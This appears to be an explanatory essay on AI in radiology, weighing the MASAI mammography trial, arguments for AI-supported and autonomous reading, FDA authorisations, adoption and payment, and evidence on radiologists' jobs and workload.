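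An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose between two screening rounds, after a screening that found nothing. Radiologists missed some of these cancers, and others grew quickly after the scan. The MASAI trial showed that AI-supported reading was non-inferior to double reading on this measure, meaning that it was not worse by more than a margin set in advance. The interval cancer rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it (95 percent confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), so the data are compatible with anything from 35 percent fewer interval cancers to 18 percent more. The 12 percent reduction amounts to about 82 women with AI against 93 without it, and could easily be chance.

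Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only 0.21 per 1,000, or about 0.6 at the most favourable end of the confidence interval. So most of the extra cancers would probably not have come to light before the next screening round. Finding them sooner may still have helped if they would have grown into something harder to treat. Some may never have caused harm, in which case the women received treatment they did not need. Results from later rounds should help to distinguish these two groups.

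### Topol's call for AI in every mammogram

A week after the interval-cancer results came out on 30 January 2026, Topol argued in *Why All Mammograms Should Incorporate A.I.* (2026) that they should set a new standard of care. He also cited studies from ordinary practice in Germany, the United States, Sweden and South Korea in which AI-supported reading found more cancers. His case is good on detection but weaker on what happens afterwards, because he treats the 12 percent difference in interval cancers as a real reduction and concludes that AI had a preventive role. He also stresses the 16 percent fewer invasive interval cancers and 27 percent fewer of certain more aggressive types. Those figures are even less certain, because they are based on fewer women than the 82 and 93 behind the 12 percent difference.

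Topol does not discuss the difference between non-inferiority and a proven reduction in interval cancers. He does answer a related objection, that nobody has shown AI in mammography helps women live longer. He says "it is not hard to connect the dots" from interval cancers to survival, but this argument depends on a fall in interval cancers, which the trial did not establish. He also suggests that further large trials, now under way in Norway and the United States, may be unnecessary, and that a control group without AI might be unethical. The confidence interval is so wide that there is still a good reason to finish those trials.

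The other difficulty is that American screening normally uses one radiologist per mammogram. MASAI saved work mostly by removing the second reader, which an American clinic doesn't have. Copying the Swedish scheme exactly would increase the clinic's readings by about 16 percent, because the mammograms that scored 10 would need another radiologist. Topol recognizes this problem and proposes a "delegation strategy", in which AI separates out the very low-risk scans. He expects this to save a lot of work even with single reading.

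It might, but a clinic would save the most by letting AI clear those scans without a radiologist, and MASAI did not test that. Topol cites an American study in which a single radiologist supported by AI found 21.6 percent more cancers. The study compared 208,891 women with 370,692 others and did not assign them at random. PRISM, an American trial now under way, is due to include 400,000 women and should give a better answer. For now, there is much better evidence that American radiologists would find more cancers with AI than that they could safely read fewer scans.

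### The case for AI alone

In August 2026 the investor Vinod Khosla, Ezekiel Emanuel, who had co-written the 2016 forecast about radiologists' work, and others argued in JAMA that even role separation leaves too much to the doctor. In the opening of their essay, which Khosla Ventures reprinted as *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, they say that AI already rivals or beats physicians at five tasks: questioning patients, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing standard treatment and managing chronic disease. They argue that where AI is consistently better than people, it also does better alone than with people, because doctors who try to correct it introduce more errors than they remove. According to Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), they expect such AI to be ready for some, maybe many, areas of medical work by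 2030.

The essay relies partly on a meta-analysis of 106 experiments from many fields. According to MIT Sloan's *Humans and AI* (2024), people and AI together often made worse decisions than the better of the two alone. The result depended on whether people or AI did better alone. In one of MIT Sloan's examples, people classified images of birds with 81 percent accuracy, AI with 73 percent, and the two together with 90 percent. Thomas Malone, one of the researchers, thinks that people who are better at a task are probably also better at knowing when to trust the AI.

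This supports the essay's general rule, although none of the essay's five tasks is reading a scan. The chest X-ray experiment partly fits the rule, but AI can be better on average and still be worse on a recognisable group of cases. CheXpert beat most radiologists overall but did worse than they did on the X-rays where its predictions were uncertain, so giving it every case would have wasted the radiologists' knowledge. The meta-analysis also describes how people have combined their judgement with AI so far, but the brain-tumour study suggests that a different arrangement, with the radiologist supporting the model, might do better than AI alone.

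Some replies avoided the question of accuracy. John Whyte, the head of the American Medical Association, asked whether anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them. Among those who addressed the question, the physician Vinay Prasad thought it entirely possible that AI alone would make many decisions better than a doctor with AI. Ranji, in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, urged caution because of medicine's long experience with quality improvement. Wachter (2026), in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited*, agreed that AI will eventually make sense of messy real cases, but thought the essay neglected everything doctors offer besides diagnosis and choice of treatment.

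UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026) reports that in October two physicians, Parsons and Rodman, argued that doctors must remain accountable for treatment decisions however accurate AI becomes. Somebody has to weigh the patient's circumstances, accept the risk and answer for the outcome. This argument is stronger for the doctor who treats the patient than for the radiologist, who usually reports findings to that doctor.

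Topol does not appear to have replied to the essay. In 2025 he had already accepted one of its premises, that AI alone can outperform a doctor who uses it, but he and Rajpurkar concluded that AI should take some of the cases, not all of them. Rajpurkar told RSNA that "the entire conversation changes" once AI can competently handle the range of tasks that a senior trainee doctor does.

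## How radiology has adopted AI, and what happened to radiologists' jobs

AI changes radiologists' jobs only when hospitals adopt it, however well it does in trials. By September 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides what medical devices companies may sell, had authorised 1,230 AI devices for radiology. A hospital may never buy an authorised device, and if it does, a radiologist will usually still read every scan. The count, which people often cite in arguments about replacement, is therefore weaker evidence than it looks.

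### Tools that regulators have cleared

The FDA's list contains 1,614 AI devices, according to Mesko's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026). Radiology has 76 percent of them, and cardiology is second with 154 devices. The FDA authorised 18 AI devices of all kinds in 2016, the year of Hinton's prediction, and 335 in 2025. These figures are undercounts because the FDA finds the devices by searching public summaries for AI terms, as IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026) explains.

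Authorisation does not require much proof of benefit. About 96 percent of the devices came through the 510(k) route, in which a company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. IntuitionLabs cites a review of 691 devices, of which only 1.6 percent had reported data from a randomised trial and fewer than 1 percent had reported patient outcomes.

As of September 2026, Mesko had found no authorised device that uses generative AI, the kind that writes text, but one may be coming. In June the FDA gave "breakthrough" status to a program from the company Aidoc that drafts chest X-ray reports, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026). The status gives the program priority review but does not allow Aidoc to sell it.

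### Tools in routine use

Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, first published in the magazine Works in Progress in September 2025, quotes an estimate that about 48 percent of radiologists were using AI at all in 2024. AuntMinnie's 2026 opinion piece *Replacing radiologists doesn't remove risk* puts the American share at roughly half. Both figures count a radiologist who runs one stroke program on a few scans the same as one who uses AI all day, so they don't measure how much of the work involves AI. In a 2025 survey, only 19 percent of respondents who had begun piloting or deploying AI in radiology reported a high degree of success.

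Payment seems to matter a great deal to the adoption of AI in radiology. By mid-2024 Medicare, the public insurance for older Americans, had set a payment for only about ten AI devices. In November 2026 the research company MedScout concluded that payment determines which imaging tools spread, according to Imaging Technology News' *MedScout Releases '27 Radiology Market Outlook* (2026).

An older generation of software shows that payment can drive adoption, and that wide adoption is little evidence that software works. As Mousa recounts, the FDA approved computer-aided detection for mammograms in 1998, and from 2001 the government paid radiologists $7 more per screening mammogram if they used it. By 2010 they were using it on about 74 percent of the country's mammograms. But researchers who compared 43 community clinics found that the seven that had adopted the software did 20 percent more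 biopsies and found no more cancer. Medicare stopped the extra payment in 2018.

Today's breast-screening software has produced better results, and Germany has gone furthest in using it. The PRAIM study followed 463,094 women at 12 German screening centres, 260,739 of whom had their mammograms read with AI support. Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it. If the two groups were otherwise alike, radiologists found about 260 more cancers with AI than they would have without it. But the study did not assign women at random, so the groups may have differed. Vara, the Berlin company that makes the software, initiated the study.

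Vara says more than 60 percent of Germany's screening programme now runs on its software. The exact share is uncertain because the company's figures differ across three documents, as Constantin (2026) notes in *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI*. Still, the software is used on a national scale, and radiologists continue to read the mammograms.

American women have much less access to AI mammogram readings. In early 2026 Topol wrote that they could get one for a screening mammogram only from RadNet, a chain with more than 400 locations in eight states, and that it cost the patient $40. He called such charges unacceptable and suggested paying the software company something like $1 per scan. Americans have over 40 million mammograms a year, so AI readings for all of them would cost about $1.6 billion at $40 each, or about $40 million at $1 each. Topol's case for using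 AI on every mammogram therefore depends on lower prices as well as the trial results.

### Tools that read without a radiologist

AI does read some scans autonomously, but on a small scale. The best-known system, ChestLink, reports a chest X-ray only when it classifies it as normal with high confidence. It has European certification, and the imaging company Sectra now owns it, according to AuntMinnie's *Sectra completes acquisition of AI firm Oxipit*. AuntMinnieEurope's *Oxipit secures Lithuanian ChestLink contract* describes a clinic in Kaunas, Lithuania, that uses it for routine health checks on employees, drivers and people going to work abroad.

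The Kaunas clinic does about 110,000 chest examinations a year. ChestLink could report 26 percent of them, according to a company statement in Journal of Cyber Policy's *Kaunas city polyclinic picks ChestLink to speed up preventative health checks*. That would be about 28,600 X-rays, though the percentage is an estimate from the clinic's data, not a count of reports sent out. The clinic is also an unusually easy setting, because most people who come for a health check are healthy. In June 2025 the developer, Oxipit, announced a first pilot in Norway.

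Mammography followed in September 2026, when Vara received the first European certification for software that reports clearly normal screening mammograms with no radiologist involved. All other mammograms still go to at least one radiologist. A monitoring system tracks cancer detection, recalls and equipment changes at each site, and returns the site to full radiologist reading if the figures go outside set limits. The software could save radiologists a lot of work, since about 97 percent of screening mammograms are normal. But Constantin notes that Vara's main study tested a different way of using the software, and Vara does not expect screening programmes to adopt autonomous reading immediately.

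### Pay, vacancies and training places

Demand for radiologists has been strong. American training programmes offered a record 1,208 places in diagnostic radiology in 2025, 4 percent more than in 2024, and vacancy rates were the highest on record, according to Mousa. Average pay was $520,000, which made radiology the second-best-paid medical specialty. That was 48 percent more than in 2015, but US consumer prices rose by over a third in that time, so the real increase was closer to a tenth. The New York Times reported in May 2025 that the Mayo Clinic's radiology staff had grown by 55 percent since 2016, to more than 400 radiologists.

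Pay and vacancies are better evidence of AI's effect on radiologists' jobs than headcounts alone. Headcounts partly reflect how many doctors entered training years earlier, and one successful hospital group can grow while others shrink. If AI had been taking over much of the work, hospitals should have found it easier to fill their posts.

Two other figures often appear in this discussion and are easy to misread. The American College of Radiology projects that the number of radiologists will grow 26 percent by 2055, or less than 1 percent a year. This is a projection of supply, not of how many radiologists hospitals will need. Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, describes a shortage of about 600 people in the San Francisco Bay Area, but these are radiologic technologists, who operate the scanners, not radiologists. A lack of technologists could even leave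 radiologists with less to do, because there would be fewer scans to read.

### Why the jobs did not disappear

One explanation, which Hinton now gives, is that doctors order more scans when reading them gets cheaper. Mousa supports it with evidence from the early 2000s, when hospitals replaced film with digital images. At Vancouver General Hospital, radiologists' productivity rose by 27 percent for plain X-rays and 98 percent for CT within a year. For patients discharged from emergency departments, the typical wait for an X-ray report fell from 76 hours to 38. Between 2000 and 2008, the number of scans per 1,000 insured Americans rose by 60 percent, and no radiologists lost their jobs.

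Researchers measured all of those changes, but showing that faster reading caused the extra scans is harder, because the scanners were getting faster too. Extending this argument from digital images to AI is conjecture. Mousa doesn't measure how many extra scans doctors have ordered because of AI, and if half of radiologists don't use it, AI can hardly be the main reason that demand is high.

Radiologists also do a lot besides reading images. A 2012 study of staff radiologists at three hospitals found that they spent 36 percent of their time on image interpretation, but that figure is old and comes from a narrow sample. One reader of Mousa's article objected that many radiologists now work remotely and do almost nothing but read images. Other duties would do little to protect those radiologists' jobs from AI.

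The software also has well-documented limits. Most programs look for a single finding on one type of scan. About 60 percent of the models are for stroke, breast cancer or lung cancer, which account for only a minority of the scans that Americans have. According to AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals*, two thirds of the 740 manufacturers with an authorised AI device have just one. A hospital that wants broad coverage therefore has to combine products from many companies. A model's accuracy can fall by as much as 20 percentage points when it is used at a new hospital. One radiologist told Mousa about a program that mistakes surgical staples for bleeding.

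Langlotz says in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology’s Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that detection and triage software can slow radiologists down because they have to check which of its findings are real.

This explanation is weakening, however. DAMO RADAR, Alibaba's model for abdominal CT, looks for 146 conditions on a single scan. Earlier models needed doctors to mark the disease on each training image, which could take two years for one condition. DAMO RADAR learned mostly from ordinary scans and radiologists' existing reports on them. It first identifies each organ, then matches it to the relevant part of the report, so that a small abnormality in the pancreas is not lost among hundreds of images of normal tissue.

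The comparison with radiologists used CT scans from 300 patients. Only three of the 26 radiologists beat the model, all of them among the 11 senior ones, according to The Paper (2026), in *首个专家级通用医疗影像AI登上《科学》*. Real diagnosis also draws on symptoms, history and laboratory results, but a model that outperforms eight of 11 senior radiologists across 18 organs is not a narrow tool in the old sense. The developers have released the code and the trained model, so anyone can download it.

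The remaining barriers are legal and financial. For most imaging software, FDA rules require a licensed physician to read the scan and sign the report. To do without the physician, a company must prove, among other things, that its program will reject scans it cannot handle. Malpractice insurers are also wary, because one faulty program could harm many patients at once. Some policies cover only interpretations that a licensed physician has reviewed, and the insurer Berkley has a clause called "Absolute AI Exclusion".

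These rules are documented, but how many jobs they have saved is a guess. Measuring that would require comparing similar hospitals with and without the rules, and Mousa cites no such comparison. The question also had little practical importance for most of the past decade, because few hospitals had software they would have trusted to read scans alone. The rules will matter more as models like DAMO RADAR spread.

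### How many more scans would keep radiologists busy

In the Swedish MASAI trial, AI cut the number of readings by 44 percent. The trial didn't measure hours, but this illustration assumes that AI would cut radiologists' reading time by the same percentage. The 2012 study found that radiologists spent 36 percent of their working time reading.

If the number of scans stayed the same, total work would fall by 0.36 × 0.44, or about 16 percent. A department of 100 radiologists would then have work for 84. How many more scans would keep all 100 busy depends on the rest of the job:

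- If the other work grows in step with the scans, volume has to rise by a factor of 1 / (1 − 0.36 × 0.44) = 1.19, or 19 percent.
- If the other work does not grow at all, reading has to fill the whole gap, and volume has to rise by a factor of 1 / (1 − 0.44) = 1.79, or 79 percent.

The true figure is probably between the two, because more scans mean more phone calls to surgeons but not more teaching. For a remote radiologist assumed to spend 90 percent of the time reading scans, the range is 66 to 79 percent.

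From 2000 to 2008, American scan volume per insured patient grew by about 6 percent a year. At that rate, volume grows 19 percent in three years and 79 percent in ten. So a saving of this size would not necessarily eliminate any jobs if hospitals adopted the software gradually. If they all adopted it within a year or two, they could need fewer radiologists for some time, even with demand growing quickly.

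### What this means for Topol's argument

Topol said that the job would survive, and it has. But he expected it to survive because radiologists would hand simple reading to AI and do other work instead. There is little sign of that so far, and radiologists still read nearly everything. The job has survived partly because the shift Topol recommended has barely begun, so the past ten years are weak evidence of what will happen when AI takes over simple reading.

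Pay and vacancy figures don't show whether patients got any of the time that AI freed. To find out, researchers would need to repeat something like the 2012 time study in departments that use AI heavily. The indirect evidence is not encouraging for Topol. MedScout found that hospitals short of radiologists buy AI to get more scans read. Scans per radiologist also rose after one hospital system introduced software for blood clots in the lungs, though the software may not have caused the rise. Patients benefit if they get results sooner, but that doesn't give them a longer conversation with a doctor.

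Others think AI's replacement of radiologists has only been delayed. Hinton maintains that he was wrong about the timing but not the direction. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, said that AI could replace "a great deal of radiologists" now, according to AuntMinnie. Hospital leaders who take this view see regulation as the main obstacle. If they are right, radiologists' jobs depend on rules that a legislature or an insurer could change fairly quickly, and a decade of full employment is weak evidence about the next decade.

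The evidence offered for replacing radiologists now is weaker than the claim. David Lubarsky, a hospital executive who appeared on a panel with Katz, later said he had made a narrower point. Rad AI's *Radiologists Aren't Being Replaced by AI* quotes him as saying that AI is right 99.97 percent of the time for low-risk patients with "an essentially negative scan". Taken literally, this figure is how often AI recognises a normal scan as normal, and a program that called every scan normal would score 100 percent. A hospital that wants to stop reading those scans needs to know how many of the patients AI clears are ill.

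The prediction that AI will replace radiologists could still come true later than expected, and without a date it is very hard to refute. It would gain real support if screening programmes began letting AI clear normal mammograms and vacancies for radiologists then fell. Vara's certification makes it possible for AI to clear normal mammograms in Europe, while hospitals in the United States are still struggling to fill radiologist posts.
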